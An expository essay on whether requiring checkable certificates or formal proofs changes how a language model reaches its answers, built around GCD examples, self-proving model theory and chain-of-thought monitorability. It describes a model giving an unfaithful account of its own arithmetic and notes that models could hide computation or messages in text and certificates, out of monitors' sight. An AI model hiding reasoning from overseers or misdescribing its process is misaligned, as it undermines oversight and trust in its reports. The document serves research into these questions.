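# Does requiring machine-checked justifications change what a model computes?

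## Certificates, checkers and the route to an answer

In computer science, a certificate is extra output that a program produces with its answer so that a second program, the checker, can verify that the answer is correct. The checker accepts or rejects the certificate, usually with much less work than it took to find the answer. Developers now apply the same idea to AI by having a language model answer a mathematical question and supply a formal proof, which a checker tests. If the proof is valid, users don't have to trust the model to accept its answer.

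It is much less clear what the certificate reveals about the model. A model that must always supply one might come to work out its answers by constructing the certificate, or it might work them out as it would have anyway and learn to write certificates as an extra skill. The outputs could be identical in both cases. No published study appears to have trained matched models with and without a certificate requirement and compared their internals, so the evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from written reasoning that no program checks.

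### A certificate for 53

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of 212 and 159, meaning the largest whole number that divides both, is 53. Suppose a program gives this answer and adds the numbers 1 and −1. Those two numbers are a certificate, because

53 = 1·212 − 1·159.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two numbers, 212 and 159, to explain its checker. The checker confirms that the sum equals the claimed answer and that this answer divides both numbers. This takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

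This is enough because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. And 53 is itself a common divisor, since 212 = 4·53 and 159 = 3·53.

Both parts of the check are needed. The false claim that the GCD is 106 passes the combination test, since 2·212 − 2·159 = 106, but fails the divisibility test, since 106 does not divide 159. The false claim that it is 1 passes the divisibility test but fails the combination test, since every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. This checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer. A checker that accepts one only with a small known probability also counts as sound.

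This certificate is one of infinitely many, and the checker accepts any of them. The coefficients 4 and −5 also work, since 848 − 795 = 53. Because 3·212 = 4·159, adding 3 to the first coefficient and subtracting 4 from the second leaves the total unchanged, however many times the step is repeated. Proving that every valid pair arises this way is an exercise in *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026).

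The certificate also does not determine the route, the internal computation by which a program or model arrives at its answer. Euclid's algorithm divides 212 by 159, leaving a remainder of 53, then divides 159 by 53, leaving no remainder, and returns 53, the last non-zero remainder. A different program could factorize both numbers and pick out the common factor. A language model might produce the answer because this pair appeared in its training data. All three can return 53 and the coefficients 1 and −1.

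For ordinary software this is an advantage. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) stress in their survey, *Certifying Algorithms*, that users do not need to know how a program computed its certificate, so they can rely on programs too complicated for them to understand. Their interest in the subject began with a bug in LEDA, a software library that Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher maintained. One of its programs decided whether a network of points and lines can be drawn flat without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing that had no crossings. They took some days to find the mistake, and concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form the user can easily check.

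### What Lean checks

A pair of coefficients works as a certificate only for GCDs. For mathematics in general, the certificate is a formal proof and the checker is a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language whose small trusted core checks proofs. Someone first has to translate the problem from ordinary language into a formal statement, which is called formalization. In Lean the example becomes `Nat.gcd 212 159 = 53`. Lean accepts a proof that follows the divisibility argument above or one that has Lean compute the GCD.

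The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, describes the trusted core, or kernel, as a minimal program that only checks finished proofs. The tools that search for proofs are outside the kernel, so a bug in one of them cannot turn a false statement into a theorem. *What is the kernel?*, a page from a guide to Lean's checker, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant that meets it can use any procedure to find proofs, however complicated, as long as it outputs them in a small core language, so the procedure can be an AI model.

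According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. For example, if a person formalizing a question about the GCD of 212 and 159 types 195 instead of 159, Lean will accept a proof that the GCD is 1. The proof is correct for 212 and 195, but it doesn't answer the original question.

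### Correct, valid and faithful

People who ask whether a model "showed its work" can be asking whether its answer is correct, whether its justification is valid, or whether that justification is faithful. A certificate is valid if it passes every check, as is a trace, the written intermediate steps a model produces on the way to an answer. A justification is faithful if it matches the route the model took to its answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers, for measuring the three separately, and point out that a trace can reflect exactly what the model relied on and still be wrong.

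The GCD example shows that correctness, validity and faithfulness don't always occur together. A model that answers 53 and offers the coefficients 2 and −1 has a correct answer but an invalid certificate, since 2 × 212 − 159 is 265. A model that miscalculates 212 − 159 as 51, writes that down and answers 51 as a result has a wrong answer and a faithful but invalid trace. A model that recalls 53 from its training data and then writes out the steps of Euclid's algorithm has a correct answer and a valid but unfaithful trace. If the checker is sound, a valid certificate guarantees that the answer is correct, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

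Researchers have observed the last of these situations in a real model. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which covered sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it got the result, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. No program checked this plain-English explanation, but one that checks school arithmetic would have passed it, because carrying the one is a valid way to reach 95.

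Barez and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly, requiring the reasoning to be correct as well as true to the model's process. A definition that requires only a match with the process suits certificates better, because the checker already determines whether they are correct.

It is also harder to say what "faithful" means for a certificate that is only a pair of coefficients. A trace describes steps and can misdescribe them, but the numbers 1 and −1 don't describe any steps. Calling them faithful can only mean that they, or the computation that produced them, contributed to producing 53.

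### How a language model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. At each step it takes in the whole text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and the process repeats. The formula, as *CausalFlip* (2026) gives it for a prompt x and output tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, is a product:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · p(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) · …

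The probability of each token depends only on earlier tokens, so text that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it. Amit and colleagues trained what they call self-proving models to write the answer first, so that the model "commits" to an output and only then proves it. If the certificate comes first, it can influence the answer, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

A model may compute an answer and its certificate in a different order from the one it writes them in. To produce each token, the network performs many layers of arithmetic, and it reaches its answer through the intermediate numbers, called activations. An answer-first model may already have the coefficients 1 and −1 somewhere in its activations when it writes 53, and a certificate-first model may have 53 in its activations before it writes the first coefficient.

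### Four arrangements

The model may find the coefficients first and then compute the answer from them, as 1·212 − 1·159. If so, changing the coefficients should have a predictable effect on the answer. Replacing them with 2 and −1 should change the answer to 265. Replacing them with 4 and −5 should leave it at 53, which is a useful control because it alters the certificate just as visibly.

The answer and the certificate might instead come from shared intermediate results, as they do in the extended version of Euclid's algorithm. Dividing 212 by 159 gives a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 53. The remainder becomes the answer, and the quotient supplies the coefficient −1 in the certificate. Overwriting the finished coefficients doesn't change the answer. Overwriting the remainder with 54 halfway through makes both the answer and the certificate wrong, and the algorithm ends with 3 as its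 answer and 3 as its first coefficient.

The model may instead reach 53 by some other means and then fit a certificate to it. Dividing everything by 53 leaves 4x + 3y = 1, which is easy to solve by trial. In this case, disturbing the certificate has no effect on the answer, but disturbing the answer should change the certificate. LEDA's first certifying program for networks that can't be drawn without crossing lines worked this way. It first determined that a network was impossible to draw, then deleted lines one at a time for as long as the rest stayed impossible, until only a small, recognizable obstacle remained. The certificates were good but played no part in the decision.

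The remaining possibility is that the model produces the answer and the coefficients in parallel, for example by recalling 53 from training while computing the coefficients from 212 and 159. Disturbing either one then leaves the other unchanged. Such a model can also give correct coefficients with a wrong answer.

Fitted and parallel certificates come from a separate channel, meaning computation that produces the certificate but plays no part in producing the answer. For a fitted certificate, this channel takes the answer as input. The table gives the predictions for changes made inside the model before it has written anything.

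| Arrangement | Change the certificate | Change the answer | Change a step leading to the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer read off the certificate | Answer changes | Certificate stays | Answer changes |
| Shared intermediate results | Answer stays | Certificate stays | Answer changes, if the step is a shared one |
| Certificate fitted to the answer | Answer stays | Certificate changes | Answer stays, if the step comes after the answer |
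| Parallel production | Answer stays | Certificate stays | Answer stays |

The obvious experiment is to alter the certificate and check whether the answer changes. This only separates the top row from the rest, because an answer that doesn't change may still share most of its computation with the certificate.

The textbook algorithm does not fit neatly into one row either. The version that Amit and colleagues print computes the GCD and the first coefficient side by side, which is sharing, and then calculates the second coefficient from the GCD as (53 − 212)/159 = −1, which is fitting.

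In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew up a related scheme for ordinary written reasoning, without certificates. They altered either the instruction or the written steps, held the other fixed, and checked whether the answer changed. They call the model's behavior reasoning if the steps determine the answer, and explaining if the instruction influences the answer but the steps do not. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, replacing the numbers in the written steps with random ones cut accuracy on school word problems from 74% to 2%, but on long additions only from 78% to 76%. So one model can work differently on two kinds of arithmetic. In a follow-up, *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) judge that a model's real behavior is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

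### Probes and interventions

To tell the arrangements apart, researchers have to look inside the model or tamper with it. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from activations. To test for the GCD, researchers could give a model thousands of pairs of numbers, record its activations just before it writes anything, and train the probe to predict the GCD from them. If the probe does well on new pairs, the information was there before the first written token, but the probe cannot show whether the model used it.

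An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's text or activations, made to see what changes downstream. Editing the text is simple. An experimenter can replace a written coefficient, for example, and let the model continue. But if the model writes its answer first, editing the text that follows cannot change that answer, so the experimenter has to change the activations instead. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models that carry out their intermediate steps in activations rather than words. The experimenters overwrite the activations at one step, and also read from the activations which answers the model still favors.

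The result of editing a model's trace can mislead whether or not the answer changes. Barez and colleagues describe backup pathways, where one route to an answer can take over if another is blocked. In their example, a model still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace. The unchanged answer shows that the model could do without the step, but it is weaker evidence that the model was not using the step before. Conversely, if an edited trace is unlike anything in the model's training data, the answer may change for that reason alone.

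### Why the route matters

Someone who only wants the GCD of 212 and 159 doesn't need to know how the model found it, because the certificate passes and the answer is 53. Some researchers take a similar view of AI in general. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says it is more productive to talk about what the models can do than about the mechanism behind it. That position is hard to fault when a sound checker exists.

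It no longer holds where answers can't be checked. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replies in the same essay that "you want the right answer for the right reason", and not only in fields where a program can verify the result. A developer might train a model on problems with certificates and then use it on questions that have none. A record of valid certificates doesn't show whether the model read its answers off them. If it did, the habit of working through something checkable might carry over to the new questions. If the certificates came from a separate channel, the model has no such habit to carry over, and its answers are only as good as whatever produced them all along.

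## What a sound checker guarantees and what it leaves open

People who use a checker want to know how far they can trust an answer that passes, and how often a model will produce one. Amit and colleagues formalize both questions in their theory of self-proving models. The theory covers single certificates and also interactive proofs, in which the checker can send the model queries over several rounds before it accepts or rejects. The GCD coefficients are the simplest case, a certificate that the model sends in one message without any queries from the checker.

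### Completeness, soundness and verifiability

Let x be a question, F*(x) its correct answer and y the model's answer. In the theory, a "prover" is whatever sends messages to the checker, whether a language model, an ordinary program or a person.

Completeness means that at least one prover can always get the checker to accept the correct answer:

Pr[checker accepts F*(x)] = 1, for every x.

Soundness means that no prover can get it to accept a wrong answer, except with a small probability s, called the soundness error:

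Pr[checker accepts y] ≤ s, for every prover, every x and every y ≠ F*(x).

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A checker that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. The checker should also do less work than an honest prover, since otherwise it could compute the answer itself.

Both conditions concern the checker and leave open whether any particular model can produce certificates that pass. For that, Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability, β. It is the probability that the checker accepts, when x comes from the kind of questions the model will face and the model supplies both y and the certificate. They then show that

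Pr[y is correct] ≥ β − s.

A model's verifiability, β, is the probability that its answer is accepted and correct plus the probability that it is accepted and wrong. The first can't exceed the probability that the answer is correct, and the second can't exceed the checker's soundness error, s, so the model must be correct with probability at least β − s. If verifiability is 96% and the soundness error is 1%, the model must be right at least 95% of the time. High accuracy doesn't guarantee high verifiability, since a model could answer every question correctly and never write a valid certificate.

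That bound is an average over many questions. In a lecture on the theory, *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) contrasts this with the case of someone who has one question and one answer. That person can't tell from a 99% test score whether this answer is among the other 1%. Soundness helps because it applies to each question separately. If the answer is wrong, the checker rejects it with probability at least 1 − s.

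The bound s limits the chance that the checker accepts a given wrong answer, not the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. Suppose s is 1% and a weak model answers 10,000 questions, 100 of them correctly and with valid certificates. The checker accepts those 100, and on average it may also accept up to 99 of the 9,900 wrong answers, so nearly half of what it accepts could be wrong. Repeating the check with fresh randomness quickly reduces this share, since two independent runs lower s to 0.01%. The GCD checker uses no randomness and has s = 0, so it never accepts a wrong answer.

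### Why acceptance does not identify the route

Soundness holds against every prover, including one with unlimited computing power that knows the checker's code, so users learn little about the model from an acceptance. The checker's decision can depend only on the messages it receives. If a developer replaced a model that runs Euclid's algorithm with a huge lookup table that wrote the same text with the same probabilities, β and s would not change.

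When valid certificates are hard to find, acceptance gives some evidence about where the certificate came from. A factor of a thousand-digit product of two large primes is too hard to guess, so a model that supplies one must have had some means of getting it, even if it only saw the number in training. But the model might still have reached its answer some other way. A checker of answers also doesn't prove that a particular model produced a particular output, which is a separate question that cryptographic proofs can address.

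### The training loss in both orders

Since the checker can't enforce a route, any effect on the route has to come from somewhere else, and training is the obvious candidate. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce a quantity called the loss. When the training data contains the desired text, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text. Write c for the certificate. For an answer-first model the loss is

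−log p(y | x) − log p(c | x, y),

and for a certificate-first model it is

−log p(c | x) − log p(y | x, c).

Neither formula has a term for the activations. Two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one derives its answer from the certificate and the other computes the answer first and then fits the certificate to it. A model can bring the second term of the certificate-first loss to zero while ignoring c, even though c appears in that term, because x alone determines the GCD of two numbers.

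In an extreme case, a network can learn to write certificates without any change to how it computes its answers. Suppose an answer-first network uses one set of weights, θ₁, for the answer and another, θ₂, for the certificate, with no connection between them. The loss is then L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂), so training updates θ₁ according to L₁ alone, just as it would without the certificate requirement.

In a language model, however, the same weights process the answer and the certificate, so an adjustment that improves one can alter the other. If a network learns to compute the quotient of 212 and 159 for a coefficient in the certificate, that quotient also becomes available for the answer. Network size matters too, because a small network may not have room for two separate procedures and can reduce its loss further by using one for both purposes. This pressure is weaker in a large network. Many settings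 of the weights also give the same loss, and training reaches some of them more easily than others. The formulas don't determine whether training will favor shared computation or settle on a quick way to the answer before the network has learned anything about certificates.

The two training methods that Amit and colleagues propose link the answer and the certificate a little more closely than the ordinary loss does. Transcript Learning trains on correct answers followed by valid certificates. It scales each update by the model's current probability for the whole text, so a low-probability certificate also slows learning of the answer. But for a single training example, the update has the same direction as with the ordinary loss. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), the model writes its own answer and certificate, and the weights change only if the checker accepts, so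 a correct answer with an invalid certificate is not reinforced. RLVF therefore strengthens answers mainly on questions where the model can also certify them. This might favor computations that produce both, but RLVF still can't distinguish two computations that produce the same text.

Amit and colleagues also prove that, given enough examples, Transcript Learning yields a model with verifiability of at least 1 − ε for a chosen small ε. Their proof relies on simplifying assumptions that real networks don't generally meet, such as concavity, which rules out getting stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best overall. Even under those assumptions, the theorem bounds how often the checker accepts the model's output and doesn't determine how the model produces it.

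### Training, text and filtering

A developer who says a model "must" provide certificates could mean that training rewards them, that the model has to write one before it answers, or that software discards answers without a valid one. Many systems combine these requirements, but each affects the answer differently.

Training can change how the model computes its answers, because it changes the weights. Any such change persists after training, even on questions for which nobody requests a certificate. Of the three, only training could give the model a lasting habit of reaching its answers through something checkable.

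If a model writes the certificate first, the certificate is in its context when it generates the answer. This can affect the answer even if the model was never trained on certificates, but the effect ends with the run. If the model writes the answer first, it draws every token of y from p(y | x), which doesn't involve c, so the certificate cannot affect the answer in the same run. If the developer shows the model its rejected certificate and asks it to try again, that certificate becomes part of the question for a new run and can influence the new answer.

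A filter acts only after the model has finished. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right and writes valid certificates for 600 of those. If the checker has s = 0, the filter releases 600 answers and holds back the other 400, half of which are correct. The accuracy of the answers users see rises from 80% to 100%, although the model computed every answer just as it would have without the filter.

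Filtering can still make it look as though the model has changed how it computes answers. If a model recalls some GCDs from training and works out others with Euclid's algorithm, and its certificates pass more often for the ones it works out, then those will make up a larger share of the released answers than of all the answers it produces. A researcher who studied only released answers could mistake this selection for a change in the model. The model does change if the developer trains it on the answers that pass, as in RLVF.

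### Certificates that contain the answer

A model most plausibly derives its answer from the certificate when it writes the certificate first and the certificate already contains the answer. For example, suppose a model must say whether 91 is prime and give a factorization as the certificate if it isn't. Once it has written 7 × 13, answering "no" takes almost no further work, so training seems unlikely to build a second, harder way to get the answer. This dependence is less likely for a GCD, because computing the answer from the certificate's coefficients takes two multiplications and an addition, and a model with a quicker way to recognize the GCD might keep using it.

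However, a certificate can contain the answer even when the model found the answer first. To prove `Nat.gcd 212 159 = 53` in Lean, for example, a model has to put 53 into the statement before it starts on the proof, so the certificate contains an answer the model already had.

Some questions are also much easier to answer than to certify in the required form. For example, a model might have to certify that a number is not prime by giving its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is a prime other than 2, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. For a thousand-digit product of two large primes, a computer can run this test quickly, but no known method lets today's computers find the factors in a reasonable time. The model could therefore get the answer right and still be unable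 to supply the certificate. If it had to write the factors first, it might write wrong ones and still answer correctly.

Amit and colleagues discuss a related case from cryptography, where someone wants a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Testing whether p is prime is easy, but factoring p − 1 is generally hard. They suggest generating training examples by choosing the prime factors first, multiplying them, adding 1 and testing whether the result is prime. The model can then learn from valid certificates that would be hard to find by starting from p. They warn that a model trained on such data may learn patterns in how the examples were constructed instead of a general method, so its certificates could be valid on similar examples even if it hasn't learned to solve the problem in general.

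How hard a certificate is to produce depends on what the developer asks for. The number 2 is a certificate that 91 is composite, because a checker can divide 2^90 by 91 and find that the remainder isn't 1. A model that used Fermat's test with base 2 would have this certificate with no extra work. But the checker then does about as much work as the model, which defeats part of the purpose of a certificate.

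### Problems too long for one pass

The other argument for coupling is that a model may be unable to solve some problems without writing out intermediate steps. Most language models are transformers, networks that produce each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Within a pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from the last layer can reach the first only if the model writes a token and reads it on the next pass. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows therefore has to go through the text.

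Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this limit precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through something a person could interpret, such as a written token. They measure it by breaking the network into operations on one or two numbers and looking for the longest chain in which each operation depends on the result of the one before. Adding four numbers counts as two steps, since the network can add both pairs at once and then add the two sums.

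The definition takes the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so wasteful programming doesn't count as depth. It also limits the circuit's size, because a gigantic lookup table could otherwise make almost any computation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3, a family of Google models, the bounds run from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest, at the maximum text length. The formula for the largest is

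11,322 + 20 · log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to a single pass. Writing is far more productive: a certificate of 200 tokens gives the model 200 further passes, each of which can build on the last.

A model that has to answer a hard enough problem immediately will therefore fail, while one that writes a certificate first may succeed because the certificate carries the intermediate results. Complexity theory gives some support for the idea that such problems exist. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that computers can solve in a reasonable time, including one form of planning under uncertainty, have no shallow circuits. The Gemma figures are only upper limits, and nobody has shown that training finds ways to use all the steps available.

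The argument also shows only that some of the model's text must contain the intermediate results of the computation. If the model writes free-form notes before its certificate, those notes can contain them. A step-by-step formal derivation is a better candidate for holding them than a pair of coefficients, which is too short to record a long series of divisions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in principle hide computation in ordinary-looking text. A model could also hide information in a certificate by using its choice among the many valid pairs of coefficients to store something unrelated to the GCD.

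The measured depth can depend heavily on which tokens count as interpretable, which is a matter of judgment. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that refines a whole block of text over many rounds. It puts the bound on the model's depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the intermediate rounds are opaque, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. Training against a checker raises a similar question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect written reasoning to be readable mainly because models learn to write by imitating people, and they consider this argument weaker when training also rewards something else. Rewarding valid certificates is one such case. A follow-up, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), is more permissive because, under its definition, text that starts out rooted in natural language keeps that status through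 reinforcement learning.

### What models solve without visible reasoning

The argument from depth applies only to problems a model can't solve without writing anything down, and models have quickly become able to solve harder problems that way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this with mathematics problems and published the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that were estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

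A broader test had a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on 37 sets of tasks, with an instruction to begin its reply with the final answer ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning). The paper estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people between 15 and 40 minutes, against about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks and assumed it would fail them all. Without that assumption, their method gives about two and a half hours for the short-answer tasks.

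The individual scores are more useful for judging the argument from depth. One task requires the model to follow a chain of lookups, where each result determines where to look next. Astra solved all of these, with chains of up to ten steps, while GPT-5.5 solved 63%. But Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 20% of the problems that required computing a hash, a scrambled summary of some data. Writing could therefore still be necessary for some problems, even for Astra, but it no longer is for a ten-step chain of lookups.

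Ordinary progress seems likely to let models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their base model is better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture also help. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Looping gives a model more consecutive steps per token without adding layers, so a looped transformer might be able to solve a problem without writing even when an ordinary one could not.

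Longer text can also help a model regardless of its content. When researchers testing Astra added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, its score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. The numbers contained no hint of the solution, but they gave the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. If a model becomes more accurate when it writes a certificate first, part of the gain may come from the extra tokens alone. An experimenter can test for this by replacing the certificate with irrelevant text of the same length.

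## Models trained to give a greatest common divisor and prove it

Amit and colleagues tested their theory by training small transformers to compute GCDs, with and without certificates. Because the models share a task and an architecture, this is the closest to a matched comparison in the literature. But it covers only outputs, since they counted correct answers and accepted certificates and did not examine the activations. They later published a revised paper as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025).

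### What the models learned to write

The network has 8 layers and 6.3 million weights (an early version of the paper also gives 6.7 million). It started from random weights and trained on about 10 million pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The sampling was log-uniform, so numbers between 10 and 100 came up as often as numbers between 1,000 and 10,000. The main models read and write numbers in base 210, where one token can represent any value from 0 to 209.

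The answer-only model is trained on the two inputs followed by their GCD. Plain transcripts add the certificate, a pair of numbers called Bézout coefficients, like those in the 212 and 159 example. Annotated transcripts also include steps of the extended Euclidean algorithm between the answer and the coefficients.

For the inputs 46 and 39, the GCD is 1 and the certificate is −11 and 13, since −11·46 + 13·39 = 1. The algorithm gets there through these steps:

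| Remainder | Coefficient of 46 | Quotient |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1 | 1 |
| 39 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |

Each remainder equals its coefficient times 46 plus some multiple of 39. For example, 4 = −5·46 + 6·39. To get the next line, the algorithm multiplies the last line by the quotient in the second-to-last line, then subtracts the result from the second-to-last line. The next line after those shown therefore has a remainder of 4 − 1·3 = 1 and a coefficient of −5 − 1·6 = −11.

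Annotations stop at a fixed cutoff. If the cutoff is three, the model writes the answer, 1, then the first three lines of the table, and then has to give the coefficients, −11 and 13, without writing the remaining lines. The steps can help it find the coefficients but not the answer, which it has already written.

### Correct answers without proofs

| Training | Correct | Correct and proved | Correct but not proved |
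|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Plain transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Plain transcripts, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

This checker never accepts a wrong answer, so the last column is the difference between the two columns before it. The early version of the paper lists the annotated model's proved rate as 96.7%. RLVF, the reinforcement learning method that rewards accepted certificates, started from a model that could prove fewer than half its answers. The RLVF run took over a month on one graphics processor, while each run in the study of annotation cutoffs took about 75 minutes.

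The model trained on plain transcripts gives a correct answer with a certificate that fails on about 38 inputs in 100, so the network can learn to find GCDs without learning to certify them. The annotated model is further evidence of this, since it proves 36 more answers per 100 than the plain one but is no more accurate. However, accuracy had little room to improve, because the plain model already got 98.8% of answers right.

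If anything, learning certificates slightly reduced accuracy, from 99.8% to 98.8%, or ten more mistakes on a test set of 1,000 pairs. The choice of test pairs probably doesn't explain a difference this large, but differences between training runs might.

The gap between correct answers and valid certificates doesn't establish that the network computes them separately. Given 46 and 39, a network could compute every quotient and remainder correctly, down to the remainder of 1, and make an error only in the coefficients. It would then give a correct answer and an invalid certificate, even though the two shared most of their computation. For the 60% of inputs where both are correct, the counts are equally compatible with one shared computation and with two separate ones.

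### How much happens between the written steps

Amit and colleagues varied the annotation cutoff to test whether the models were only carrying out the arithmetic they wrote down. A model that did only this could certify only the pairs on which Euclid's algorithm finishes within the cutoff. Among pairs drawn from the training distribution, 47% need at most three steps, 63% at most four and 75% at most five. The models produced more valid certificates as the cutoff rose, and at every cutoff they certified more pairs than this limit allows. They must therefore have completed some certificates without writing all the steps.

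The plain-transcript model writes no steps, yet it certifies 60.3% of pairs. Euclid's algorithm needs three steps or fewer on only 47% of pairs, so the model must also certify some that take four or more steps, amounting to at least 13% of all pairs. The network computes the coefficients for these pairs in its activations, by Euclid's method or some other.

The cutoff experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the steps themselves, because a higher cutoff also gives the model more tokens to write before the coefficients.

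### Charton's three rules

A transformer can get most GCDs right without using anything like Euclid's algorithm, as Charton (2023) found in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*. He trained 4-layer transformers to give only the answer, on pairs drawn uniformly from the numbers up to a million, and repeated this for many number bases. Three rules describe what the models answer:

1. Pairs with the same GCD get the same answer, in about 99.9% of cases.
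2. The GCDs that the model gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10, these are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25 and some larger products of 2s and 5s.
3. For any other GCD, the model gives the largest number on that list that divides it.

For example, the GCD of 300,015 and 300,030 is 15. The model answers 5 because that is the largest divisor of 15 on the base-10 list. For the same reason, it answers 1 when the GCD is 7 and 10 when the GCD is 30. Euclid's algorithm would find the 15 in two divisions, with 15 appearing as the remainder of the first.

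The base matters because the last digits of a number show some of its divisors. In base 10, a final 5 or 0 means the number is divisible by 5, but no final digit shows whether it is divisible by 3. In base 30, the last digits of the two numbers are 15 and 0, which shows that 15 divides both. Charton's base-30 models get this GCD right.

The base-10 model still scores 84.7% on random pairs, although it gets only 13 of the first 100 GCDs right. Small GCDs are far more common than large ones. The probability that two large random numbers have GCD k is about

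6/(π²k²),

which is 61% for k = 1 and 15% for k = 2. Adding up this formula for the 13 GCDs gives 84%, so the rules account for nearly all of the score. The GCD example in *Int2Int* (2025), a software framework for experiments of this kind, gives almost the same result, 84.6%, and its list of correct GCDs also begins 1, 2, 4, 5, 8.

Charton worked only from inputs and outputs, so the rules don't directly describe the network's internal computation, but the mistakes are still good evidence about it. A network that ran Euclid's algorithm with occasional errors would give scattered wrong answers, whereas these models answer 5 almost every time the GCD is 15. Charton concludes that the models learn a kind of sieve that sorts pairs by the divisors they share and is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm.

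With more training, the sieve can grow, and the second rule then has to include small primes that do not divide the base. The other two rules stay the same. One base-1000 model made no visible progress for about 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each, then went from 0.2% to 93% accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 within five epochs. Log-uniform inputs also help, raising the number of correct GCDs in base 10 from 13 to 48.

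The third rule failed when Charton made all GCDs equally common in training. A base-10 model still gave the same answer for all pairs with GCD 1, 3, 7 or 9, but that answer changed from 1 at one test to 73 two epochs later. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 4% over those two epochs, even though it still grouped pairs in much the same way.

### Whether self-proving models use a sieve

No one has shown that Charton's rules describe the self-proving models, and the two experiments differ. Charton's basic models were trained on numbers up to a million, drawn uniformly, while Amit and colleagues used numbers up to 10,000, drawn log-uniformly. Charton's network has separate parts for processing the question and generating the answer, whereas the self-proving network processes both as a single sequence. The self-proving models also learned to write certificates, which might have changed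 how they find the GCD.

Their high accuracy doesn't rule out a sieve. Charton's best base-210 model trained on log-uniform inputs scored 98.5% on random pairs but got 40 of the first 100 GCDs wrong. A sieve also doesn't need a large network. In base 30, a one-layer model with fewer than 300,000 weights scored 93.3%, and a model with 714 million weights scored 93.4%. A network of 6.3 million weights therefore probably has room for both a sieve and a separate procedure for certificates.

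Amit and colleagues trained models on plain transcripts in 68 bases and got a few percentage points more valid certificates when the base had more distinct prime factors. That would fit a sieve, but it is only weak evidence of how the models find the coefficients, because a certificate can pass only if the GCD is right. A base that makes the answers more accurate can therefore also increase the number of valid certificates.

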